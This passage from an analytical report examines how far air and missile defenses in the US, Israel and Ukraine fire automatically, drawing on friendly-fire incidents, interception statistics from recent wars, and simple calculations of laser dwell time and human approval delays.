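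In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) used a task closer to air defense. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. How hard the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be also mattered.

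Neither experiment tested trained crews who expected to die if they failed to fire. But the result for people with a little knowledge fits Hawley's description of operators who knew the procedures and understood little about the system. It suggests that a short course could increase misplaced trust before longer training reduces it.

Hawley thinks that a large ballistic missile attack clearly requires automatic fire, and that a crew that distrusts the system too much could be overwhelmed in such an attack. He wants operators to learn from experience when to trust the machine, which is difficult for crews who move on to other jobs before they become proficient.

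### How Aegis crews set rules in advance

The US Navy's Aegis system can fire by itself at some tracks and require an operator's approval for others. Crews set this in advance with rules that the Navy calls doctrine statements, which Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018). A rule can select tracks by their speed, altitude, range, direction and reply to the identification query.

A rule might, for example, permit automatic fire in the sector facing a hostile coast, at any object within 30 km that flies below 100 meters, approaches faster than 250 m/s and sends no friendly reply. Outside that sector, or for a slower and higher track, the crew would have to approve each shot. Several rules can be active together, so one ship can have a human in the loop for aircraft and on the loop for missiles.

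The captain of an Aegis ship approves the rules beforehand, when there is time to argue about them, and decides when to activate them. Operators can halt an engagement, and turning a physical key stops all firing. Scharre considers this practice better than the Army's handling of Patriot because Aegis crews treat the automation as a way to carry out decisions they have already made.

Doctrine statements are a form of pre-delegation, which means authorizing fire in advance under stated conditions. They let a commander widen one limit while keeping the others, for example by extending the range but excluding the direction from which friendly aircraft return. But they depend on accurate data, so a rule that exempts friendly aircraft protects them only while the identification equipment works.

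### Recent friendly fire

That equipment was not working properly aboard the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg on December 22, 2024. The ship was defending the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against missiles and drones from the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel group. It fired two missiles at two of the carrier's F/A-18s as they came in to land. The crew of one jet ejected and the jet was lost, while the other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

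Investigators described many failures. The Gettysburg had sailed with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's data link to other ships and aircraft kept failing, and the sailors on watch did not know that the identification system was faulty. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. They labeled the two jets "unknown" and then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

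The Navy mainly blamed the captain. Investigators found his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given everything the crew could have known, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The published accounts do not specify the ship's firing mode. They attribute the shots to a person's decision, so the case shows how faulty data can mislead a human in the loop and is not evidence against automatic fire.

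It also shows that a veto can be slow. Someone called over the radio for the ship to stop shooting, but the strike group's watch officer did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times. The two launches had taken place within about a minute.

The Navy relieved the captain a month later and started 15 training initiatives. It also found that the identification fault affected other ships, and has spent more than $55 million to correct Aegis deficiencies. Those repairs would matter even more to a ship in automatic mode. If a crew had activated something like the illustrative rule above, with a higher altitude limit, a fast jet coming in to land could have met every condition of the rule if its friendly replies were lost.

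The war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026 has produced more cases. On March 2, local time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defenses, which suggested a ground battery. Later reports pointed to a pilot instead. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* said a single Kuwaiti fighter may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones, though Central Command had not confirmed it. If the later reports are right, automatic engagement played no part. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reported that Iranian airmen said their own intrusion had caused the confusion. In October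 the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the jets only as friendly-fire losses.

On December 4 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz, where Iranian drones and missiles had just threatened ships and American forces. Central Command's preliminary finding blames "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft," according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). The command is still investigating and has not said how the mistake happened.

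### Has the accepted standard of control already fallen?

Bode and Watts see a longer trend behind such accidents. In their view, militaries have added automatic functions to air defense one at a time, each to deal with a faster threat, and have gradually reduced the operator's role to watching and approving. Militaries still call this human control, and few people object because the weapons are defensive. Over decades, they argue, governments have come to regard a minimal human role as normal and appropriate, although they never openly agreed to that standard. Bode and Watts fear that governments will apply the same standard to new autonomous weapons.

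Some of the best evidence for their account comes from Hawley, who does not object to automatic defense as such. American policy has long required "positive human control" of automated air defenses, but in his experience officials consider the requirement met if someone is sitting at the console. The Army's use of Patriot between 1991 and 2003 also fits their account closely.

Automation may have saved lives in 2003. The nine ballistic missiles could have killed many more people than the two mistaken shots did, and a crew handling every step itself might have missed them. This is a good argument for automatic fire at ballistic missiles, but it does little to justify the broad criteria that the Tornado met, since the inquiry thought tighter criteria would have suited the Iraqi threat better.

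Another reply is that people make the same mistakes. Bode and Watts examine the Patriot cases alongside three airliner shootdowns in which a person decided to fire. The captain of the Gettysburg also decided to fire. Bode and Watts could answer that these people relied on what their machines showed them, so their decisions were less independent than they looked. That is persuasive for the Gettysburg, but it also means that requiring a person to approve each shot would not have prevented the accident. We can't tell from the known cases whether automatic firing or human approval is safer, because nobody has counted how often crews correctly held their fire in either mode.

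The response to the accidents also casts some doubt on the claim that standards have fallen. The Air Force took away Patriot's freedom to fire, the Defense Science Board asked for more human control, and the Navy removed a captain. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who readied the launchers because, it said, he could have stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought that was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Militaries still hold individuals responsible for mistaken shots, but have not always given them the training, information and time needed to prevent them.

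## How do Israel and Ukraine defend whole countries against mass attack?

Israel and Ukraine face attacks far larger than the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot crews engaged in 2003, and each must protect a whole country for years. If the number of incoming weapons forces commanders to let machines fire, these two countries should be among the first where it happens. Much of the evidence comes from officials, manufacturers and news media in countries at war, which publish more about how many weapons were stopped than about who gave permission to fire.

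### How Iron Dome sorts rockets

Iron Dome has protected Israeli towns since 2011, mainly from rockets and mortar shells. An engagement begins when its radar detects a rocket soon after launch. Many of these rockets are unguided, so once the motor burns out, only gravity and the air affect their path, and a computer can predict where they will land.

A simplified version of the calculation ignores the air. For a rocket at height *h* that is climbing at speed *v* and moving forward at speed *u*:

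*Time to impact = (v + √(v² + 2gh)) ÷ g*

*Distance to impact = u × time to impact*

Here *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². A rocket that is 3,000 meters up, climbing at 200 m/s and moving forward at 300 m/s, will land in about 52 seconds, nearly 16 km farther on. If the radar's measurement of the forward speed is off by 1 percent, the predicted landing point will be off by about 160 meters. Iron Dome therefore predicts an area where the rocket will probably land. *The Irony of the Iron Dome* (Richemond-Barak and Feinberg, 2016) calls this area the polygon. More radar readings shrink it, but waiting for them leaves less time to intercept the rocket.

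The computer then compares the predicted impact area with a map of what Israel wants to protect. If the rocket is heading for the sea or the desert, the battery doesn't fire. In CSIS's *Missile Defense in Israel* (2023), Moshe Patel, who directs the government agency that develops Israel's missile defenses, said that almost 1,500 rockets were fired from Gaza in a round of fighting in May 2023 and at least a quarter came down inside Gaza. Those rockets, and others that fell in the sea, didn't need to be intercepted.

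Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, a trade-press account, reports that the software marks each remaining rocket in red and, within a few seconds, compares more than 800 ways to intercept it with different launchers and interceptors. It accounts for no-fire zones and friendly aircraft. It displays the best plan and requests the operator's permission to launch. The operator can approve that plan, pick another from the list, or order a particular unit to fire.

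This filter works only for weapons on a predictable path. A drone or cruise missile over an empty field can still turn toward a town. Patel acknowledged the problem and added that Israel's enemies can fit rockets with navigation systems very cheaply. As they do, Israel can safely ignore fewer rockets, and its operators will have more decisions to make.

### Who fires Iron Dome?

Published accounts disagree about how automatic Iron Dome is. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg call it autonomous because it can identify, track and engage targets "without human interference." Another academic article, by Block, calls it a human-in-the-loop technology. An Iron Dome operator told Israel Today about having to decide "in a flash" which rockets to shoot down, and the magazine reported that soldiers always make the final decision.

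Patel's account is the most useful because he has worked on Iron Dome's development. He said the designers first thought operators would have no time to intervene, but that the system lets them do so anyway. The software recommends whether to shoot, but the operator can launch even when it predicts only a 50 percent chance of success, or refuse when it predicts certain success.

It is unclear from these sources whether Iron Dome launches an interceptor if the operator does nothing. If it does, the operator is on the loop instead of in it. Defense Update's description suggests an operator in the loop, but Patel's word "intervene" could fit either arrangement. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg describe what the technology can do, as part of a legal argument for exempting such defenses from any future rules on autonomous weapons. Iron Dome could have an automatic mode that crews seldom use, as Patriot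 did in the 1980s.

Human approval can be a weak safeguard, as an accident in March 2018 shows. Iron Dome launched about a dozen interceptors, at roughly $50,000 each, at machine-gun fire from Gaza, according to The War Zone's *Watch Iron Dome Accidentally Launch 11 Interceptors At Machine Gun Fire*. General Zvika Haimovich blamed an overly sensitive system, which had misidentified the bullets as a ballistic threat to an Israeli community. "We had five seconds to decide," he said. This suggests that people took part in the decision, but they had little chance to discover in five seconds that the threat was false.

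### David's Sling and Arrow

Israel has two more layers above Iron Dome. David's Sling, in service since 2017, has a longer range and covers gaps between Iron Dome batteries. Arrow 2 and Arrow 3 stop long-range ballistic missiles, and Arrow 3 does so above the atmosphere. Each system has its own control center, partly so that losing one does not disable the rest, but the centers share a single picture of the sky.

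The software also coordinates the layers automatically. It looks for the cheapest interceptor that can stop the threat. Patel said an operator can overrule it, for example by adding a David's Sling shot where the software calculated that Iron Dome was enough.

Arrow's control center can run fully automatically or with a human in the loop at every stage of a battle, according to Army Recognition's *Golden Citron Fire Control Center (FCC)*. But Ohana, in *The IDF Soldiers Operating the Arrow Air Defense System*, a report from inside the interception center during the war that began in October 2023, wrote that one person ultimately decides when and how to press the button. IAI, Arrow's manufacturer, cites an Israeli television report that operators have a few seconds after the first warning to choose the right system. Less is public about David's Sling. Patel praised the officers who operated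 it in 2023 for letting the system "do the work," but that doesn't establish whether the officers or the system fired.

The best evidence that Israeli operators do more than click "approve" comes from Iran's attack of April 2024. In CSIS's *Israel's Missile Defense Engagements Since October 7th* (2024), Patel said that operators had changed the software's recommendation "in a lot of cases," and that this improved the results. He gave no count and has an interest in praising both the software and the crews. If he is right, these crews behaved very differently from the Patriot crews of 2003.

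### How large were the attacks on Israel?

The April 2024 attack included 120 ballistic missiles. Patel put the total at more than 550 objects, including cruise missiles, drones and fire from Iran's allies. He said very few got through but declined to give an interception rate. Spread evenly over the "20 minutes of attack" he described, the 120 ballistic missiles would arrive one every 10 seconds, which a few operators could handle one by one. But Iran had synchronized its weapons to overload the defense. About half of the Iranian missiles malfunctioned, according to *The Israel–Iran War* by the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank. Allied aircraft also destroyed many of the drones before they reached Israel.

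Iran fired another large salvo in October 2024. Israel counted more than 180 missiles, while Iran counted 200. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* suggests that the difference may be missiles that failed.

The war of June 2025 was much larger. Iran fired about 550 missiles in 12 days, according to CTech's *Israel stopped 86% of missiles and 99% of drones in Iran conflict*. Binnie's *Israeli MoD says 86% of Iranian ballistic missiles were intercepted* reported that the 86 percent was the first precise figure Israel had released for its ballistic missile defenses. The BESA Center counted 59 to 64 missiles that struck Israeli soil and assumed that a quarter of all the missiles fired had malfunctioned. On that assumption, the defenders stopped about 350 of some 410 working missiles. That is still about 85 percent, but some 120 fewer interceptions than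 86 percent of all 550 would be.

In the 2026 war, Iran fired about 650 ballistic missiles at Israel between February 28 and April 8, according to The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* (2026). The missiles killed 20 people in Israel and four Palestinians in the West Bank. The Israeli military reported intercepting about 92 percent. By March 27 it had recorded nine hits by missiles with a single warhead and 30 cases involving cluster warheads, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Iran fired nearly 30 more missiles in June, the first exchange since the April truce, according to Space War's *Israel military says Iran fired nearly 30 missiles since Sunday*.

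These totals make the individual attacks look larger than they were. i24NEWS's *IDF and US report stats from Operation Roaring Lion* reports about 227 waves, with more than 290 missiles and 500 drones, in roughly the first two weeks of the 2026 war. Each wave averaged between three and four objects, including little more than one missile. According to Shoval's *Israel reveals numbers behind Operation Roaring Lion* (2026), Iran had planned several barrages of dozens of missiles every day, but after several days the number settled at about 10 missiles a day. The Israeli military attributed the drop to its strikes on Iran's missile program, which included bombing launchers and spared Israel's operators mass salvos that might have overwhelmed them.

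The 2026 war therefore provides little evidence about whether people could approve shots against hundreds of missiles at once. April 2024 was a harder test, but a single night with many malfunctions and a strong coalition is also limited evidence.

Analysts whom The New Arab interviewed attributed the missiles that got through to cluster warheads, better Iranian planning and possibly a shortage of interceptors. None of these explanations points to slow approval. *Despite cluster challenge, Israel maintains high interception rate against Iranian missiles* (Lappin, 2026) reports that cluster warheads open at a height of almost 10 km, after which the lower layers seem to lose much of their effect. Arrow has to destroy the missile before the warhead opens.

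An Arrow 3 interceptor costs at least $2 million to $3 million, and a David's Sling interceptor costs about $1 million. In late March there were reports that Israel was saving its Arrow interceptors. The government denied a shortage, but the military acknowledged changing its interception strategy, according to All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona*. An operator who chooses the cheaper interceptor may save an Arrow that Israel needs the next night, or may let a cluster warhead open over a city. Software can apply a rule for such choices, but someone has to revise the rule as stocks fall and the enemy changes its missiles.

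### Ukraine's nightly raids

Ukraine faces far more weapons than Israel, and most of them are drones. Russia launched more than 2,100 missiles and 63,000 attack drones in the first nine months of 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*. That is about 230 drones a day. Many are Shaheds, an Iranian design that Russia also builds as the Geran. A growing number of variants now have jet engines.

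Counts for three nights in November 2026 were below that average. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia attacks Ukraine with missiles and 172 drones* (2026) covers November 7, and two reports from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, *рф атакувала Україну 117 дронами* (2026) and *рф запустила по Україні півтори сотні дронів* (2026), cover the other two nights.

| Night in November 2026 | Drones launched | Jet-powered | Shot down or jammed | Share stopped |
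|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 7 | 172 | 137 | 149 | 87% |
| November 13 | 117 | 63 | 80 | 68% |
| Late November | 155 | 83 | 110 | 71% |

Ukraine reported stopping 76 percent of the drones over these three nights, but not the other 105. On the late November night, UNN reported hits at 27 locations. The raids were spread over a very large country and many crews, so even a night with 172 drones did not necessarily require any one person to make 172 decisions. But Ukraine can't rule out targets as Iron Dome does, because a drone over farmland may be on its way to a power station.

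### Who fires in Ukraine?

Ukraine's defenses include missile systems, aircraft, electronic warfare, mobile fire teams and interceptor drones, with automated guns as an additional layer, according to UNITED24 Media, which the Ukrainian government supports. The degree of automation varies widely among these defenses.

Mobile fire teams are crews with machine guns or similar weapons, usually on trucks. Radar and other sensors can direct them to a drone, but a gunner who aims by hand also decides when to fire, so more drones require more crews.

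Jamming disrupts a drone's satellite navigation or radio link without firing a shot. People decide where to place the transmitter and when to switch it on. It then affects any vulnerable receiver within range, so nobody has to pick out each drone. The nightly counts combine jammed drones with those shot down, so they do not show what share of the drones jamming stopped.

An interceptor drone is a small aircraft that rams an attacking drone or explodes beside it. A pilot typically steers it toward the target by video, and on some models software takes over for the final approach. This does not make the engagement automatic, just as a missile steering itself after launch does not. It is unclear from public accounts how often, if ever, software in Ukraine also picks the target and launches the interceptor.

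Sky Sentinel, a turret with a heavy machine gun, cameras and software, is the clearest step toward automatic fire. Radar points it toward the drone, the cameras find the drone, and the software tracks it and calculates how far ahead to aim. UNITED24 Media reported in October 2026 that more than 12 turrets were on duty in Kyiv and that the human operator "simply monitors the system." *Sky Sentinel* (Serowik, 2026), a U.S. Army paper, describes a turret that can detect, track and engage drones autonomously.

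If both descriptions are exact, Ukraine already uses automatic engagement over its capital with a human on the loop. But "monitors" may only mean that the operator no longer has to aim, and neither source states whether the gun needs permission for its first burst. Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones* reported in early October that these guns had shot down jet-powered drones, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja ma drony odrzutowe, a Ukraina karabin z „komputerowym okiem”* (2026) noted that the claims came from Ukraine's Air Force and had no independent confirmation.

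Another Ukrainian gun shows that a crew can operate a weapon from a distance and still decide when to fire. In October 2026 a machine gun on an uncrewed boat, the Sargan-3000, shot down a Shahed at sea. *Sea drone vs. air drone* (Vivdych, 2026) describes the fight as one operator against another, because a person controlled the gun remotely and the Russian drone was also steered by radio.

### Which of the six bounds still hold?

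Israel and Ukraine mostly cover their territory with many separate weapons, so the limit on area has loosened less than the size of the two countries suggests. An Iron Dome battery reaches about 40 miles at most, and Sky Sentinel's range is so short that its developers estimate a city needs 10 to 30 turrets. Serowik recommends that the U.S. Army use similar guns for point defense. A country can therefore have a very large defense without giving any one machine authority over all of it. Israel's shared air picture and automatic coordination come closer to a single national system, especially with David's Sling and Arrow.

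Defending a whole country almost removes the limit on how long automatic engagement may be needed. A warship's crew can switch Phalanx to automatic for a few minutes and then back, but Israel and Ukraine have to be ready every night. A mode meant only for emergencies could easily become routine, as it did with Patriot after 1991, though the need for constant readiness does not prove that any automatic mode stays on all the time.

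Both countries' systems also engage more kinds of targets than before. Iron Dome began with rockets and shells and now also engages drones, and Israel has used it against debris from Arrow interceptions. Sky Sentinel's targets now include jet-powered drones. None of these targets carries a crew, so both countries have largely kept to the bound against targeting people. Identifying targets has still become harder. Patel said that moving from missile defense to combined air and missile defense requires more care to avoid civilian and friendly aircraft, and Sky Sentinel has to tell a drone from a bird.

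Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022, so a turret in Kyiv is unlikely to fire on an airliner by mistake. Bullets that miss can still fall on the city. Most countries could not accept such a closure in peacetime. Israel reopens its airspace between rounds of fighting, so its crews may have airliners overhead when an attack begins.

Human supervision is the hardest limit to judge. Israeli officials and soldiers consistently say that a person can refuse a shot. The public evidence on Sky Sentinel supports only the weaker claim that someone is watching.

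### Did volume lead to automatic fire?

So far, both countries have mostly dealt with mass attacks by means other than automatic fire. Israel ignores rockets that will do no harm, divides the rest among different layers of defense and destroys launchers before they can fire. Ukraine spreads the work over jammers, gun crews and interceptor drones, which are much cheaper than missiles. These measures reduce the number of decisions or add people to make them. They also save interceptors, which automatic fire alone would not do.

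Cost explains much of this. A Sky Sentinel turret costs about $150,000, so 12 of them cost less than one Arrow 3 interceptor. A Russian jet-powered drone costs $100,000 to $200,000, and Ukraine would soon run out of missiles if it fired one at every drone. UNITED24 Media gives this and the scale of the raids as the reasons for the turret. However, a cheap gun doesn't have to be automatic.

Speed is a better reason to automate aiming. A drone flying at 50 m/s takes 20 seconds to cover the last kilometer to a gun, but one at 150 m/s takes less than 7. A bullet that averages 700 m/s takes about 1.4 seconds to travel that kilometer, during which the faster drone moves more than 200 meters. A gunner would find it very hard to judge by eye how far ahead to aim. Software can calculate this while a person still decides whether to fire, but that person has only a few seconds to do so.

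A successful defense can also prompt larger attacks. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg found signs that Hamas responded to Iron Dome with large barrages meant to overwhelm it. They still favored such defenses because fewer civilians died for each rocket fired. If salvos keep growing, measures that preserve human approval today may not be enough later.

Group approval may already be part of how these countries defend themselves. Defense Update describes an operator approving a firing plan, but does not specify whether one approval can cover several rockets. The accounts of Sky Sentinel do not give the number of turrets one person supervises. An operator with a single turret might be able to stop a bad shot, but someone watching all of Kyiv's turrets during a raid would probably notice many mistakes only after the guns had fired.

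## Do lasers and microwave weapons push toward automatic fire?

Lasers and high-power microwaves are directed-energy weapons, which disable a target with energy instead of a projectile. Their main appeal against a mass attack is that each shot costs little. *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline* (Zomer, 2026) reports that Israel expects its Iron Beam laser to destroy a drone for a few shekels. An Iron Dome interceptor costs about $50,000, according to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper.

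The low cost of each shot also weakens two limits on mistaken fire. A crew with few interceptors has a reason to hold back when a target looks doubtful, and Phalanx runs out of bullets after about 21 seconds of firing. A laser can keep firing as long as it has power and cooling, so an automatic laser with faulty software could repeat the same mistake until someone stopped it. But each mistake would take time, because a laser has to heat a target to damage it.

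### How a laser destroys a drone

A laser heats one spot on a drone until, for example, the skin burns through, a wing weakens or the battery catches fire. This usually takes several seconds, called the dwell time, and the beam has to stay on the same spot the whole time. To keep it there, Iron Beam uses a thermal imager, a targeting system and adaptive optics, which correct for the way air distorts the beam, according to Business Standard's *A laser dome* (2026).

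A simple estimate ignores the heat that spreads away from the spot:

*Dwell time = energy needed per square centimeter × area of the spot ÷ power reaching the target*

Suppose a target's skin fails after absorbing 500 joules per square centimeter. A 20-kilowatt laser loses half its power on the way, so 10,000 watts heat a spot 10 cm wide, with an area of about 79 square centimeters. The dwell time is 500 × 79 ÷ 10,000, or about 4 seconds. A 60-kilowatt laser with the same losses would need about 1.3 seconds.

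A laser beam spreads with distance. At twice the width, it covers four times the area, and the 20-kilowatt laser needs 16 seconds. Fog, cloud, rain and dust also absorb or scatter the light, so a country that relies on lasers in clear weather still needs guns or missiles for bad weather.

Because of the dwell time, a supervisor who sees the beam settle on the wrong aircraft may be able to switch it off before it does serious damage, a chance that a gun does not give. An operator who is already watching that target could do this in 4 seconds, but is unlikely to manage it in 1.3 seconds.

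### How many drones can one laser stop?

A laser engages one target at a time and cannot switch to another until it has finished, as Gopalaswamy and Dant point out. A swarm therefore forms a queue:

*Drones stopped = time in range ÷ (dwell time + time to re-aim + any pause for approval)*

Suppose a swarm arrives all at once at 50 m/s, and the laser can hit drones between 3 km and 500 meters away, which gives it 50 seconds. Re-aiming takes 1 second, approval takes 5 seconds, and the dwell time is the same at every distance.

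| Laser | Stopped with no approval | Stopped if the laser waits for approval before each shot | Stopped if the operator approves the next target during the current shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kW, 4-second dwell | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 60 kW, 1.3-second dwell | 21 | 6 | 10 |

The last column assumes that the operator approves the first target before it comes into range. With the weaker laser, a human pause halves the number of drones stopped if the operator waits for each shot to end before considering the next target. Working one target ahead avoids this loss. With the stronger laser, the operator is the slowest part of the process even when working ahead, and removing the operator would double the number of drones stopped. The pressure for automatic fire should therefore grow as lasers become more powerful.

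Early detection can relieve that pressure. If a radar detects the swarm at 20 km, the drones take another 340 seconds to come within range. One operator could approve 68 targets in that time, far more than either laser could shoot. But the approvals would be several minutes old when the laser fired, so someone would have to check that no friendly drone had joined the group. Small drones that appear only 3 or 4 km away don't give the operator this extra time.

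A single laser could not stop a very large swarm even if it fired automatically. Against 100 drones, a base would still need ten of the weaker lasers or five of the stronger ones, and something would have to divide the targets among them. Gopalaswamy and Dant give the example of FIREFLY, a counter-drone laser of 5 to 40 kilowatts. Its specification covers what it can detect, track and defeat, but not which target it should engage first. Another part of the command system has to decide that, and when a laser can stop only ten of 30 drones, the order in which it engages them determines which 20 get through.

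### Why microwaves blur the choice of target

A high-power microwave weapon sends out short, intense pulses of radio energy. The pulses produce voltages in a drone's wiring and circuits that can reset its flight computer or burn it out. The weapon doesn't have to hold a narrow beam on one spot, so it can disable several drones at once.

The width of a microwave beam determines how many drones one burst can hit. A beam that spreads by 10 degrees is about 87 meters wide at 500 meters and 175 meters wide at 1 km. Any drone inside the beam receives some energy, but the energy falls with the square of the distance, so a drone at 1 km gets only a quarter of what it would get at 500 meters. Shielding also varies between drone models, so the same burst can bring down one drone and leave another nearby still flying.

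Microwave weapons that can hit several drones at once complicate the definition of automatic engagement, which depends on a human decision about each shot. An operator can approve a microwave burst into one part of the sky without examining any single drone in it. The operator has then approved the shot, but may not have decided that each object it hits should be a target. Jamming raises a similar difficulty, though a jammer mostly disrupts a signal, while a microwave weapon can destroy the drone's electronics.

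Microwave weapons can also make it easier to keep human approval. If 100 drones arrive in five tight clusters, and one burst can deal with each cluster, an operator needs to give five approvals instead of 100. At 5 seconds each, that takes 25 seconds instead of more than eight minutes. A military that uses such a weapon therefore has less need for automatic fire than one with a laser. But the operator must check the whole beam, including the area beyond the swarm, for friendly or civilian aircraft. That would be fairly easy over empty sea but much harder beside a busy runway.

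A rule that a person must approve each shot therefore demands much less of a microwave crew than of a laser crew. To preserve the same degree of human choice, the rule would have to limit how large an area one approval can cover, and for how long.

### Which weapons are in use?

Israel has the most combat experience with lasers, but far less than its early announcements suggested. Early versions of Iron Beam shot down about 40 drones launched by the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah in October 2024, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use*. TWZ's *Israel’s Iron Beam Laser Air Defense System Has Downed Enemy Drones* describes an interim model that Israel rushed into service. Israel's Ministry of Defense announced in *Israel MOD and Rafael Deliver First Operational High-Power Laser System* (2025) that it had delivered the first full system in December 2025.

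Iron Beam then played little part in the 2026 war with Iran. Calcalist first reported that the laser had helped intercept threats from Lebanon, but its later article *Iron Beam remains unused despite renewed drone threat from Iran and Lebanon* said the military had not yet activated it. The air force explained in May that it would need 14 batteries for the laser to have much effect. In August, according to Zomer, the military had only one, which was still not operational, and the ministry had ordered no more. *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam, pairing missiles with laser pulses* (Greenberg, 2026) reported a test of the two systems together to prepare for large swarms. By November, sources told The Jerusalem Post that Israel was building more Iron Beam batteries and would integrate its lasers more fully by the end of the year. It is unclear from public accounts whether Iron Beam's operator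 must approve each shot.

Ukraine may have used a laser against a harder target, a Russian jet-powered drone. *A Breakthrough for Air Defense?*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, relays a report that a Ukrainian-made laser shot one down for the first time. The report cites an adviser to Ukraine's president and does not establish how much of the engagement was automatic.

The U.S. Navy has put HELIOS, a roughly 60-kilowatt laser, on the destroyer USS Preble and connected it to Aegis. Defense Magazine's *The Laser Revolution in Counter-UAS* reports that the laser has engaged drones in exercises and on deployment. Aegis crews can write rules in advance for automatic fire, but it is not publicly known whether any of those rules cover the laser.

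On land, the American military is still learning how to use these weapons. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organization, is running a pilot program at five bases in the United States. Service members will run and maintain lasers and microwave weapons for a year without the company technicians who usually help, according to *U.S. military to host directed energy ‘shoot-off’ amid governmentwide counter-drone push* (Vincent, 2026). The task force's director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said both technologies could defeat drones but that the military still had to work out how to use them on a working base. He also planned a competition for December 2026, with immediate purchase orders for successful systems. *Catching up on the Pentagon's latest drone moves* (Brest, 2026) reported two further agreements for directed-energy weapons in July.

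The control mode is clearest for the Army Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser. A person fires it, and an automatic safety system can block the shot. This safety system is the automation that the Pentagon has been most eager to demonstrate in public.

### Langley and Tower 22

American bases have struggled with drones for reasons that have little to do with reaction speed. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that the base detected them but could not establish their intent, and that nobody had the authority to act. An automatic laser could have fired sooner, but only if someone had already decided that an unidentified drone over Virginia was a lawful target.

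That decision is difficult because most drones over the United States are harmless. Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports a Homeland Security estimate that the country has more than 1.7 million registered drones. Suppose one in 1,000 drones near a base is hostile, and software flags 99 percent of the hostile drones and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 drones, it would flag 99 hostile ones and 999 harmless ones. If a weapon fired at every flagged drone, about 10 of every 11 targets would be harmless.

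The January 2024 attack on Tower 22 killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40 other people. The defenders failed to identify the attacking drone because a friendly drone was returning at the same time. A laser crew would still have had to pick the right drone. A microwave burst might have disabled both, and stopping the attack would have far outweighed losing one friendly drone. But a crew that could not tell the two apart would also have had trouble identifying a friendly drone returning alone, so firing whenever in doubt could have disabled friendly drones on days with no attack.

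Gopalaswamy and Dant use both cases to argue for better rules and software between sensors and weapons, but an official inquiry might give more weight to other causes. Still, their reading of Langley fits what auditors later found at other bases. A federal law, section 130i of Title 10, lets the military act against drones that threaten certain "covered" facilities. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that official lists differed on which facilities were covered. Task & Purpose reported that some bases could not respond to drones or could respond only in limited ways.

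The Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, had begun to address this in December 2025. Its *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* summarizes a policy that replaced about ten earlier memos. Commanders may now act beyond a base's fence line, and unauthorized surveillance can count as a threat. More officials can decide which assets the law covers. The department avoided detailed criteria for engagement to give commanders more discretion.

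This policy widened human authority to act against drones and does not cover automatic fire. But its looser criteria make it harder to write a narrow rule for a machine. When a drone hovers near a fence, a commander can weigh the "totality of circumstances", the policy's standard, whereas someone would have to choose a definite speed, height or distance for software to use. A commander would also like the software to act alone at some hours, such as when a laser guards sleeping soldiers, an example that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has used.

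### The laser incidents near El Paso

Two months after the new policy, people fired lasers at the wrong targets twice in one month in Texas. On February 9, 2026, border officers near Fort Bliss used LOCUST, a 20-kilowatt laser on loan from the Pentagon, against what they thought was a cartel drone. The target was metallic party balloons, according to The Cipher Brief. Associated Press reported that the shot hit nothing, but DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) reported that the laser brought the object down.

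The officers had not coordinated with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is responsible for the safety of civil aircraft. DW reported, citing unnamed officials, that the FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the laser's risks on February 20. On the night of February 10, the FAA closed the airspace around El Paso, a city of nearly 700,000 people, for what it said would be ten days, but reopened it in less than eight hours. Airlines had canceled 14 flights by then, and medical flights had to take other routes. The administration at first blamed an incursion by cartel drones.

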